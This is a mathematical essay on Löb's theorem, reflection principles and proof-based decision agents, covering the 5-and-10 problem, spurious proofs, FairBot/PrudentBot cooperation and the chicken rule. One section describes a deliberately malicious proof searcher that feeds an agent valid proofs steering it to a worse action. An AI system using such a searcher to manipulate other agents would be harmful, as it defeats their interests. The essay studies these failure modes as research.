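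If PA is consistent, an agent that uses PA declines. If it found the proof, it would sell, and PA could prove that the agent sells by reproducing the agent's run. PA would then prove that the search never succeeds, which is Con(PA), and Gödel's second theorem rules that out. An agent that uses PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it finds a proof in a line or two and earns the dollar. If the next customer wants a ticket on the proofs of PA+1, this agent declines for the same reason as the first. To make that sale, it would need PA+2, which adds Con(PA+1).

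Going from S to S′ is safe only if S is sound. The theory T, which is PA + ¬Con(PA), is consistent if PA is, but it proves that T is inconsistent. T′ adds an axiom that implies T is consistent, so T′ is inconsistent. An agent that started with T and took this step automatically would be able to prove every statement, whereas with T it only bought one worthless ticket.

For the same reason, a proof in S′ that S is sound is no evidence that S is sound. S′ proves this because the designer made it an axiom, and T′ proves T sound in the same way.

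### The tower of stronger systems

By the argument for adding S's reflection schema, an agent that acts on what S′ proves is also committed to the soundness of S′, and can add the reflection schema for S′ too. Repeating this step gives a sequence S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, where S₁ is S′ and each later system adds the reflection schema for the one before it. Halbach quotes Alan Turing's 1939 description of such sequences, which continue past the finite stages. The system S_ω comes after all the finite stages and has all their axioms.

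S_ω cannot prove its own soundness, because it is still a formal system to which Löb's theorem applies. Any proof in S_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some Sₙ, and S_ω contains the reflection schema for Sₙ. But S_ω proves these schemas one level at a time and cannot combine them into reflection for itself. Adding the reflection schema for S_ω gives the next system, and the sequence continues from there. In 1991, the logician Solomon Feferman called reflection principles the "engines" for generating larger and larger systems. He extended the sequence through the infinite ordinals that an algorithm can describe, and held that accepting the first system already makes the later ones acceptable.

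The agent cannot prove the soundness of the system it is using, however far up the tower it goes. At level n, it has the reflection schemas for the levels below n. It can move to level n+1 to trust level n, but then it is using level n+1, which it cannot prove sound. Using the whole tower at once does not solve the problem. A program can use the axioms of all the levels only if an algorithm can list them, and in that case they form one more formal system, which does not prove its own soundness unless it is inconsistent.

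We can also prove the soundness of PA from other principles, though this takes more work than adding a reflection axiom. We extend the language with a new symbol for "true", give it axioms such as "a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are", and then prove by induction on the length of proofs that everything PA proves is true. Halbach insists that such proofs are needed, because soundness is not trivial and people have made bad mistakes even in formulating systems of pure logic. An attempted soundness proof could expose such a mistake, whereas a reflection axiom would only hide it. But the system with the truth symbol is also stronger than PA, and its own soundness is still unproved.

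### Proofs that the agent already has

The agent in the 5-and-10 problem never uses □φ → φ, because it acts only on proofs that it has found and checked. S can justify relying on such a proof without any new axioms. Write Proof(p, φ) for the sentence "p is a proof of φ in S". Then, for every particular p and φ,

S ⊢ Proof(p, φ) → φ.

For any specific p and φ, S proves Proof(p, φ) → φ. A finite check settles whether p is a proof of φ. If it is, S proves φ, and therefore the implication. If it is not, S can reproduce the check and prove ¬Proof(p, φ), from which the implication also follows. This argument does not assume that S is sound, or even consistent. Artemov (2026), in *Two Models of Consistency*, calls this principle explicit reflection. He reports that he and T. Strassen discovered it independently in 1992, and that Gödel had suggested it in a 1938 lecture that was not published until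 1995.

The sentence □φ states that a proof of φ exists but does not give one. For each number n, S proves Proof(n, φ) → φ. But unless S proves φ, it does not prove the single sentence "for every p, if p is a proof of φ, then φ", which is equivalent to □φ → φ.

For any fixed N and any sentence φ, S can prove "if φ has a proof of at most N symbols, then φ", because there are only finitely many strings to check. However, a proof that checks them one by one is far longer than N symbols, so an agent that searches only proofs of at most N symbols would not find it.

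An agent needs □φ → φ when it knows that a proof of φ exists but does not have the proof. Another program might report that it found a proof of φ in S and then deleted it. The agent might also be deciding today whether to follow a rule that will make it act tomorrow on proofs it has not yet found, or whether to hand its work to a successor whose proofs it will never see. If the proof was deleted, the agent can ask the other program to find it again and send it, and can then check it without any theory about what S proves in general. The agent cannot do this for proofs that nobody has found yet.

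The argument at the start of this section therefore fails before it reaches the question of new axioms. The agent is committed to each sentence it acts on, and it has a proof of each one. These commitments do not imply a commitment to the general claim that S proves only truths, and none of the agent's actions depend on that claim.

### Whether accepting a system commits one to its soundness

Some philosophers think people are in a different position. According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a mathematical system S is thereby committed to its soundness, even though S does not prove it. In Halbach's version the commitment repeats, so accepting S leads to S₁, S₂ and the rest of the tower. But even this version never leads to R, because each step adds axioms only about the system already accepted.

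Much of the literature treats the commitment as obvious. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, summarise an argument that derives it from two weaker principles:

- If a simple procedure turns every proof in one system into a proof in another, and a very weak theory of arithmetic can verify this, then the commitments of the first system are among those of the second.
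- If that weak theory can verify that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of a system, then "for every x, A(x)" is among the system's commitments.

Neither principle is strong on its own. The first holds if people are committed only to what their system proves, and the second adds no new theorems about numbers to a system like PA. Łełyk and Nicolai combine them by taking a formula φ(x) and adding to S, as axioms, every sentence of the form "if p is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)", for particular numbers p and n. S already proved all of these, so the enlarged system has the same theorems. Anyone who accepts the enlarged system is committed, by the principle about axioms, to the general statement "for all p and x, if p is a proof of φ(x), then φ(x)". Anyone who accepts S is then committed to it too, by the principle about turning proofs into proofs. This statement is uniform reflection, which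 is stronger than the schema □φ → φ because it covers all the numbers x at once.

The principle about axioms supplies the crucial step from particular proofs to all proofs. That principle seems innocent for the usual axioms of PA, but the argument applies it to axioms chosen because S proves each of them but not the generalisation. Someone who wants to accept nothing stronger than S can reasonably reject the principle for those axioms.

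Walter Dean's objection to the thesis relies on two positions that stop at a particular system. On William Tait's account of finitism, legitimate reasoning about finite objects is exactly what a certain system weaker than PA allows. Daniel Isaacson has proposed that PA captures exactly the truths that our understanding of the numbers makes evident, and that anything further needs other concepts. *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* accepts that the thesis, as usually read, is incompatible with such positions, and looks for a weaker commitment they could share. Brauer (2022) defends a commitment to the instances of □φ → φ.

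A commitment can also lead someone into error. Dean applies the thesis only to ω-consistent systems, which excludes T. Halbach rejects this restriction because people cannot always tell whether their system is ω-consistent, and a commitment they cannot recognise is hard to make explicit. He therefore applies the thesis to T as well, so a person who accepts T is committed to T's soundness, and hence to a contradiction. Halbach's "overthinking objection" is the worry that accepting a reasonable-looking system might commit us to everything.

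In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) defends a permission, rather than an obligation, to believe that a theory is consistent. He argues that someone who accepts a mathematical theory can reflect on it and form a warranted belief in its consistency without having justified that belief. In his view, working in the theory presupposes its consistency, and we are entitled to such presuppositions. Halbach is unpersuaded and says he would not accept this in place of a soundness proof in a logic exam.

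It is unclear how much a soundness proof would add for someone who doubts the theory. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, compares the question to a dispute about perception. "Conservatives" think that a person can learn from sight only with independent grounds for trusting it, and "liberals" think that no such grounds are needed. On the liberal view, an argument from the truth of a theory's axioms to the truth of its theorems can give a new reason to trust the theory, but on the conservative view it cannot, because anyone who follows the argument must already trust the theory. In *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2025), the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck finds fault with a range of arguments for the implicit commitment thesis and suggests that soundness proofs have the more modest role of explaining why reflection principles are true.

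At most, any of these views could license a designer to move from S to S′. The entitlement view seems the most useful, since a designer has to start from something unproved. But the move helps the agent only if S is sound, and a designer who is committed or entitled to believe that it is may still be wrong.

### Artemov's claim that PA proves its own consistency

Sergei Artemov has argued since 2019 that logicians have misread Gödel's second theorem, and that PA does prove its own consistency. He appeals to David Hilbert, who in the 1920s sought to prove mathematics consistent by elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. As Artemov reads him, consistency is an endless series of statements:

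"0 is not a proof of ⊥", "1 is not a proof of ⊥", "2 is not a proof of ⊥", …

If PA is consistent, then for each number n, PA proves "n is not a proof of ⊥" by a finite check. Con(PA) combines these statements into one sentence, "for every x, x is not a proof of ⊥". Artemov objects that this sentence is too strong, because some structures that satisfy PA's axioms contain an extra "infinite" element that meets PA's definition of a proof of ⊥ but corresponds to no real, finite proof.

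Proving each statement separately is not enough for a consistency proof, since PA must also establish that the method always works. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, therefore asks for a "selector proof". This is a computable function s that turns each number n into a proof of the nth statement, together with a proof in PA that s always succeeds:

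PA ⊢ for every x, s(x) is a proof in PA of "x is not a proof of ⊥".

His function s gets around Tarski's theorem by using partial definitions of truth. For any bound on the complexity of sentences, some formula of arithmetic defines truth for sentences up to that bound. Given a proof D in PA, s finds a bound that covers every line of D. It then constructs a proof that every line of D is true according to the corresponding formula, that 0 = 1 is not, and that D therefore does not end in 0 = 1. More complex proofs need more complex truth formulas and stronger induction axioms. If finitely many axioms were enough for every D, PA would prove Con(PA), which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

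No one seriously disputes the mathematics, and Grobner (2026) extends it to set theory in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. According to the survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), Artemov's work vindicates Hilbert's programme to some extent. Others doubt that it shows anything new about consistency. Chow (2019) replied to Artemov's first version in *Forward*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that similar results were well known. Logicians had long been able to prove, within PA, the consistency of arbitrarily large parts of PA.

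Heck (2019) gave a more damaging reply in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*. Heck considers the sentence "for every n, X proves that n is not a proof of ⊥ in X", and shows that a weak part of PA proves it for every system X that contains basic arithmetic. If X is inconsistent, X proves everything, including that n is not a proof of ⊥. If X is consistent, no n is a proof of ⊥, and X can verify this for each n by a finite check. So the sentence is provable even when X is the inconsistent system PA + 0 = 1, and a proof of it gives no information about whether X is consistent.

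Artemov answered that Heck had misunderstood him, because he had introduced this sentence only to contrast it with his real proposal. Heck replied that Artemov's official proof was just an informal version of the same thing. Artemov partly concedes the problem in the 2024 paper, where he describes a fake selector that checks whether n is a proof of ⊥ and, if so, uses the contradiction to "prove" that n is not one. PA can verify that this function always succeeds, so the function meets the formal definition of a selector proof. Artemov says that it still isn't a proof of consistency, and that seeing this requires judging the content of the argument. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he adds that his opponents need such judgements too, since they dismiss Rosser's easily provable version of consistency as contrived. That seems a fair reply to philosophers, but an agent that searches for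 formal proofs has no step at which it could make the judgement.

Selector proofs have limits. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA+1, or of any stronger system. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) finds infinitely many sound proper extensions of PA for which PA does have a selector proof of consistency.

Artemov claims that his result removes both the need for a tower of stronger systems and a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. He grants that the value of such a proof "depends on how much trust we invest into T itself", where T is any system that proves its own consistency in this way. PA + ¬Con(PA) is one of these systems by his construction. If PA is consistent, then so is PA + ¬Con(PA), and the proof reaches a true conclusion, but an agent that uses this system still buys the worthless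 ticket.

A selector proof also does not help the PA-based agent sell a ticket on the proofs of PA. For each n, PA proves that the search has not succeeded by step n, and by Artemov's result PA also proves that it can prove this for every n. But the agent still has no proof that the search never succeeds, which is what it was looking for. The designer could change the rule so that the agent sells whenever its system proves "for every n, this system proves that n is not a proof of ⊥". An agent that uses PA would then sell the ticket and, if PA is consistent, keep the dollar. But by Heck's argument, an agent that uses PA + 0 = 1 would also find the required proof, sell a ticket on its own system, and soon owe 100 dollars.

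## Valid proofs that make a bad choice come true

The agent that bought a worthless ticket chose badly because its proof system, T, proved something false. An agent can also choose badly when everything its system proves is true. It may find a valid proof that if it takes the better action, the result will be bad, and avoid the action because of that proof. Avoiding the action makes the theorem true, because a conditional with a false first part is true. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof "spurious".

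### How a sound system can prove that the agent takes 5 dollars

The 5-and-10 agent described earlier records every payoff it can prove for each action, which protects it from spurious proofs. Benson-Tilsen considers an agent that stops once it has proved one payoff for each action, then takes the action with the higher proved payoff. This agent can choose the worse action if it proves the wrong payoff first.

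Every line in the derivation below is a theorem of S. The agent "finds" a conditional if that conditional gives the first payoff the agent proves for the action.

1. A()=5 → U()=5. From the source code of U().
2. □(A()=5 → U()=5). From line 1 by D1.
3. The agent finds A()=5 → U()=5. From line 2 and the agent's source code.
4. □(A()=5) → □(A()=5). A tautology.
5. □(A()=5) → □(A()≠10). From line 4 by D2, because S proves that the agent returns only one action.
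6. □(A()=5) → □(A()=10 → U()=0). From line 5 by D2, because A()≠10 implies every conditional that begins with A()=10.
7. □(A()=5) → the agent finds A()=10 → U()=0. From line 6 and the agent's source code.
8. □(A()=5) → A()=5. From lines 3 and 7 and the agent's source code, because an agent that has found payoffs of 5 and 0 takes the 5 dollars.
9. A()=5. From line 8 by Löb's theorem.

Lines 3, 7 and 8 depend on the agent's source code, and only line 9 uses Löb's theorem. None of the nine lines assumes that S is sound. We use soundness afterwards, when we reason outside S and infer from "S proves A()=5" that the agent actually takes the 5 dollars.

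Even that step requires only that S be consistent if the agent's search is finite. If such an agent took the 10 dollars, S could reproduce its run and prove A()=10, which contradicts line 9. Benson-Tilsen's agent instead consults an oracle that reports whether a sentence has a proof of any length. S cannot reproduce the oracle's answers by a finite calculation, so Benson-Tilsen assumes soundness.

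Soundness does not help the agent here, because it guarantees that line 9 is true and therefore that the agent takes the worse action. The theorem A()=10 → U()=0 is also true, because the agent does not take the 10 dollars. Demski and Garrabrant point out that further thinking does not correct this error. The proof contains no mistake for the agent to find, and an agent that never takes the 10 dollars never sees what utility it would have received from taking them.

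### Whether the agent must believe in its own soundness

Line 8 has the form □φ → φ, and a system that proves this for every φ is inconsistent. Critics have therefore objected that the argument tacitly assumes the agent believes in its own soundness.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose an agent takes an action whenever it has a proof that it will, and that S can verify this. A proof that the agent takes the 5 dollars would then lead it to take them, so by Löb's theorem S proves that it takes them.

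The commenter on *pitfalls with proofs* mentioned earlier also objected that any system that contains PA and can verify □P → P is inconsistent. The author replied by denying having claimed □P → P. This conceded too much, because the argument does need the implication, but only for one sentence P.

The agent's code is enough for S to prove that if S proves A()=5, then A()=5 is true. Given a proof of A()=5, the agent finds payoffs of 5 and 0 and takes the 5 dollars, which makes A()=5 true. This reasoning does not assume that S is trustworthy, and the implication would hold even if S were inconsistent.

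An agent cannot make most sentences true by responding to a proof of them. "7 is even" is false whatever the agent does, and the claim that taking the $5 bill pays $10 and taking the $10 bill pays $5 is false whichever bill it takes. But "A()=5 → U()=5 and A()=10 → U()=0" is true if the agent takes the $5 bill.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the agent's procedure to the rule "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". S can prove that an agent follows this rule without proving any general claim about S's own theorems.

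The same charge came up in an online discussion of a story about an autonomous car that takes the wrong route because of a spurious proof. In the original version, the car looked for a proof that a sentence was consistent with its model of the world. A commenter pointed out that, by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system can't produce such a proof. A rule of accepting whatever is consistent would also accept some sentences along with their negations. The story's author agreed and changed the algorithm so that the car looked for a proof of the sentence itself.

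The argument did not need the faulty rule. The author explained that the car infers P from "P is provable" only when its own response to a proof of P would make P true. The commenter thought the revised story was much better but still found the car's reasoning about itself unclear, and suspected that "a proof of P exists" was being used in more than one sense. That suspicion is correct for the simplest version of the argument.

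### When the agent finds a different proof first

An agent acts on the proofs it finds, and it may stop searching before it reaches the proof of a provable sentence. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises this objection to an informal version of the derivation. If the agent stops at the first comparison of the two actions that it proves, then S must show that no proof favouring the 10 dollars comes before the proof favouring the 5 dollars. The existence of a proof favouring the 5 dollars does not show this.

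Benson-Tilsen had already marked lines 3 and 7 as steps that are not always available. If they were, we could swap the two bills throughout the derivation and prove A()=10, which would make S inconsistent.

If the agent checks shorter proofs first and stops once it has a payoff for each bill, the objection defeats the argument. In the simple 5-and-10 world, the correct payoffs have proofs of a few lines, so we can expect the agent to find those first and take the 10 dollars. S can reproduce this finite run, so it proves A()=10 and therefore A()≠5. If S also proved line 8, it would prove A()=5 by Löb's theorem and be inconsistent. So a consistent S does not prove line 8 for this agent. The derivation fails at line 7, because even if S proved A()=10 → U()=0, the agent would have found the correct payoff first.

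Line 7 does hold for some other search orders. Suppose the agent asks its oracle about one payoff at a time, starting with 5 for the 5-dollar bill and 0 for the 10-dollar bill. If S proves A()=10 → U()=0, this agent finds that conditional before any other about the 10 dollars. S can prove this from the agent's code, so every line of the derivation holds and the agent takes the 5 dollars.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* also considers an agent that looks for only one sentence, which says that taking the 5 dollars pays 5 and taking the 10 dollars pays 0. The search order then no longer matters, and S can prove the implication that Löb's theorem needs. According to the post, this result is probably not interesting, because the agent's designer has hard-coded it to look for an arbitrary sentence, and the agent can only take the 5 dollars or run forever. One reply agrees that the breakdown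 is "not at all inevitable" and that we usually have to alter an algorithm to produce it, but adds that deliberately breaking an algorithm in this way can still be instructive.

An agent can have the same weakness even if its design seems cautious. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that takes the 10 dollars by default and requires a proof before giving them up. It spends a fixed time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "A()=5 → U()=x and A()=10 → U()=y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10, and takes the 5 dollars if it finds one in which x is greater than y. With enough time to search, it finds a proof that taking the 5 dollars yields 5 and taking the 10 dollars yields 0, so it takes the 5 dollars, whatever else it has found.

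Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" with this design. A proof can move the agent to the 5 dollars, but no proof can move it back to the 10. If the agent instead acts on any comparison it finds, its choice again depends on the search order.

### Slepnev's malicious proof searcher

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* puts the bias into a separate program, Q(), which supplies a proof to the decision-making program, A(). Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10.

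```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof in S of
       "A(Q())=a → U()=u, and A(Q())≠a → U()≤u"
       for some action a and number u:
        return a
    otherwise choose an action in some other way

Q():
    check the proofs of S in order
    until one of them proves X
    return that proof
```

X is the sentence "A(Q())=1 → U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5". It means that action 1 yields 5 and no alternative yields more. A proof P cannot contain a statement about A(P), because P would have to be longer than itself. X therefore contains Q(), a short program that generates the proof, and quining lets X and Q() refer to each other.

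Suppose S proves X. Q() skips every other theorem until it finds a proof of X, which it returns. A() checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1, so U() returns 5. The first half of X is then true because the payoff is 5, and the second half is true because A() returned nothing else. This reasoning can be formalized in S, so S proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, S proves X. Q() therefore halts, and A() takes the worse action.

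The search-order objection does not apply, because Q() cannot stop early at a different proof. Checking the proof does not help A() either. An earlier section showed that an agent can rely on a proof it has checked without assuming that S is sound. Here A() checks the proof correctly and X is true, but A() still receives 5 when it could have received 10.

One reader of the post suspected that S was unsound because it proves that alternatives to action 1 yield at most 5, but then noticed that this conditional becomes true once A() returns 1. Slepnev concludes that a proof searcher can be unsafe for this kind of agent even if it returns only valid proofs.

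Q() is malicious by design, but Slepnev argues that a designer could build a bad searcher by accident. Suppose that U() performs a long and complicated calculation before it returns the 10. The natural proof that an alternative to action 1 is best has to work through that calculation. The spurious proof for action 1 never needs to consider what happens when A() returns something else, so it stays about the same length and can be much shorter than the natural proof. A designer might let the agent start with the actions that are likely to have shorter proofs, thinking this a harmless way to save time, and the agent could then find the spurious proof first. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* likewise expects a search by length to find the correct proof first in simple worlds, but thinks that a spurious proof becomes more likely to come first as the world gets more complicated.

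A spurious proof can also lead to the right action. If the long calculation ends with U() returning 0 instead of 10, action 1 is the best choice, but the agent may still choose it because of the spurious proof, which doesn't include working out what the alternative would return.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

The same reasoning can make two programs cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise.

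Two FairBots might seem doomed to defect, since each cooperates only if it has a proof that the other does. But let C₁ be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and C₂ the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". From the two programs, PA proves □C₁ → C₂ and □C₂ → C₁. A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof about each, so PA also proves

□(C₁ and C₂) → (C₁ and C₂).

PA proves by Löb's theorem that two FairBots cooperate with each other, and so they do. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof. The proof doesn't rely on the two programs being copies, so FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate too. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a version of itself written in another language.

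To show that nobody can exploit FairBot, its designer needs PA to be sound. When FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the opponent cooperates, and soundness makes that theorem true. (If both programs halt, consistency is enough, as with payoffs.)

Two FairBots can cooperate with each other even if one uses an unsound proof system. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using T, which is PA + ¬Con(PA), cooperates with a FairBot using PA+1. The two systems contradict each other, but both extend PA, and the argument above needs only what PA proves. However, an opponent that cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise can exploit the FairBot using T. T proves that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates, but the opponent actually defects.

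FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, because FairBot could defect and receive 3 instead of 2. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, and few people would feel obliged to help the virus spread in return.

Their PrudentBot avoids this waste by making two checks. It cooperates with an opponent only if

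- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails PrudentBot's check and PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot does defect against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, it could prove that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to Con(PA), which PA does not prove and PA+1 has as an axiom.

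The same problem arises when PrudentBot meets its copy. If PrudentBot made both checks in PA, it could not confirm that the copy defects against DefectBot, and the two would defect against each other. In PA+1 the check succeeds, and PA can verify this because a proof exists. PrudentBot then cooperates if PA proves that the copy cooperates. This is FairBot's condition, so mutual cooperation follows by Löb's theorem. A stronger system, such as PA+2, would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it exploitable.

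### Searches with a length limit

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined above, depend on whether a proof exists, however long, so no computer could run them. The commenter on the story about the car made the related objection that the car examines proofs of at most a million characters, while Löb's theorem concerns a system with no length limit.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for limited searches. Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose that S proves:

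for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

Then there is a threshold above which S proves p(k) for every k.

How fast f must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when S has to verify that it is a proof. Critch expects this increase to be roughly proportional to the proof's original length in practical proof systems. In that case, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits needed to write k.

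FairBotₖ searches for proofs of at most k characters. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy". S proves from FairBotₖ's program that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. The length bound f(k) is therefore k, which grows much faster than log k, so FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy once k is large enough.

Critch put this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists. All of them predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Most expected each program to wait for the other until both searches ran out. But S can prove a general statement about all large k instead of following this regress step by step, and the length of that proof does not depend on k. Applying the statement to a particular k adds little more than the length of writing k down. For large k, the resulting proof fits easily within k characters, so FairBotₖ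 finds it.

Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, provided that each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates and searches longer proofs when the other's source code is longer. The bounded theorem also applies to the agent that takes the 10 dollars by default. If its search is long enough, it finds the spurious proof and takes the 5 dollars.

Nobody has established whether a million characters would be enough for a particular agent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists the size of the threshold as an open problem. He suggests showing that one specific proof system meets a condition in Critch's theorem, then using a repaired version of the cooperation argument to calculate an explicit threshold for FairBotₖ. He also proposes running the search for two simple agents in a weak system and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

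### The action that a proof triggers

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specify such a proof system in full and check their results with the proof assistant Lean. They assume the system is sound. Their DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a limit on proof length. They compare it with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

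The proof system treats the words "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically. Swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them in DupocBot's program gives CupodBot. So when the two bots play each other with the same length limit, exactly one of them cooperates, by symmetry. It can't be DupocBot, because with a sound proof system DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, which settles a problem that Critch and two colleagues left open in 2022.

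With a large enough limit, two DupocBots playing each other find proofs of cooperation and both cooperate. By the same symmetry, two CupodBots find proofs of defection and both defect. The DupocBots receive 2 each and the CupodBots only 1 each, even though CupodBot looks more trusting because it cooperates by default.

In both games, the proofs are valid and the theorems are true. No stronger guarantee about the proof system could distinguish the good outcome from the bad one, because both games use the same system and their proofs match line by line. The outcomes differ because, when each bot finds its proof, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. Löb's theorem applies to both because it does not depend on which action has the higher payoff.

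In the 5-and-10 problem, a true theorem is not enough for the agent to choose well. FairBot needs to know what its opponent actually does, and a true theorem can establish that. Slepnev's agent uses "A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5" to judge what it would receive if it acted differently. That conditional is true only because the agent does not act differently, so its truth gives no information about the payoff the agent gave up.

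## Acting against any proof of one's own action, and the soundness this requires

The spurious proof in the 5-and-10 problem relies on a theorem that the agent does not take the 10 dollars. Nesov's remedy was to make such theorems impossible. Before looking at payoffs, the agent checks whether S proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, the agent takes that action at once. A sound S proves nothing false, so it cannot prove that the agent will avoid an action that the agent then takes.

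This instruction is known as the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov dates it to April 2011 in a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* and gives an early wording, "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The rule protects the agent only if S meets a standard that lies between consistency and soundness and rises with the number of actions.

### The oracle agent

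Slepnev and Nesov's agent faces Newcomb's problem. Action 1 takes only the closed box and action 2 takes both boxes.

```
U():
    box1 = 1,000
    box2 = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    if A() = 1: return box2
    if A() = 2: return box1 + box2

A():
    for each action a, in order:
        if S proves "A()≠a": return a
    for each action a:
        find a number u such that S proves "A()=a → U()=u"
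        if there is none: give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

A() finds out what S proves by consulting an oracle like the one in Benson-Tilsen's agent. One reader objected that an oracle can't answer questions about programs that consult it. Slepnev replied that it can't answer all such questions, but that A() uses the oracle only to determine whether a search through the proofs of S ever succeeds. That search doesn't use the oracle, even though it looks for a proof of a sentence about a program that does.

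Two lemmas show that the agent takes only the closed box.

*Lemma 1. S proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000.* Both follow from the code of U(). If A() returns 1, the closed box holds a million and U() returns its contents. If A() returns 2, the closed box is empty and U() returns the thousand from the other box.

*Lemma 2. If S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.* Suppose S also proved A()=1 → U()=42. U() cannot return two different numbers, so S would prove A()≠1. The chicken rule would then make the agent take an action that S proves it does not take, so S would have proved something false. The same argument works for action 2.

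The agent therefore records a million for action 1 and a thousand for action 2, and takes action 1. The same argument applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs.

If S proves a payoff for every action, the agent returns the action S proves to be best. In some worlds S does not, and the agent gives up. Slepnev hoped that the worlds where the agent succeeds would roughly match the "fair" problems, where only the agent's action affects the payoff, but admitted he had no strong argument for this.

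### "Inconsistent" or "unsound"

In the proof of Lemma 2, Slepnev originally wrote that the agent's action would make S "inconsistent". He changed the word to "unsound" after a reader called Misha objected.

If the agent takes an action that S proves it does not take, S has a false theorem. S is inconsistent only if it also proves that the agent takes the action. If the agent had made only a finite search, S could prove this by reproducing the run. But the oracle agent's run also includes the oracle's answers. S can prove the positive answers, by D1, but not the negative ones. A negative answer, "S does not prove φ", implies that S is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency.

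In Misha's example, the agent checks action 2 before action 1, and S proves A()≠1 but not A()≠2, so the agent returns 1. To prove A()=1, S would need to prove that the first check failed, and hence that S is consistent. S therefore does not prove A()=1, and no contradiction follows. In the code above, the agent checks action 1 first, so no failed check comes before it, and "inconsistent" would have been the right word for that action.

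### What n actions require

We write Aₙ for "A() returns action n" and assume the agent checks the actions in numerical order. S has the agent's code and a definition of the oracle's answers. □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, so □²⊥, or □□⊥, means "S proves that S is inconsistent".

For the first action, S proves the following:

1. □¬A₁ → A₁. From the code, because nothing comes before the first check.
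2. □□¬A₁ → □A₁. From line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □¬A₁ → □□¬A₁. An instance of D3.
4. □¬A₁ → □A₁. From lines 2 and 3.
5. □¬A₁ → □⊥. From line 4, because proofs of A₁ and ¬A₁ combine into a proof of ⊥.

So if S is consistent, it does not prove that the agent avoids action 1. For the second action, the agent might already have stopped at the first check:

1. □¬A₂ → (A₂ or □¬A₁). From the code.
2. □¬A₂ → (A₂ or □⊥). From line 1 and the result for action 1.
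3. □□¬A₂ → □(A₂ or □⊥). From line 2 by D1 and D2.
4. □¬A₂ → □(A₂ or □⊥). From line 3 by D3.
5. □¬A₂ → □□⊥. From line 4, because proofs of ¬A₂ and of "A₂ or □⊥" combine into a proof of □⊥.

The general step has the same form. Suppose that S proves □¬Aᵢ → □ⁱ⊥ for every i below n. By D3, S also proves □ⁱ⊥ → □ⁱ⁺¹⊥, so each of these conclusions implies □ⁿ⁻¹⊥. Then:

1. □¬Aₙ → (Aₙ or □ⁿ⁻¹⊥). From the code and the results for the earlier actions.
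2. □¬Aₙ → □(Aₙ or □ⁿ⁻¹⊥). From line 1 by D1, D2 and D3.
3. □¬Aₙ → □ⁿ⊥. From line 2, because proofs of ¬Aₙ and of "Aₙ or □ⁿ⁻¹⊥" combine into a proof of □ⁿ⁻¹⊥.

The derivation uses only the code and Löb's three facts, so its conclusions are true of S even if S has false axioms.

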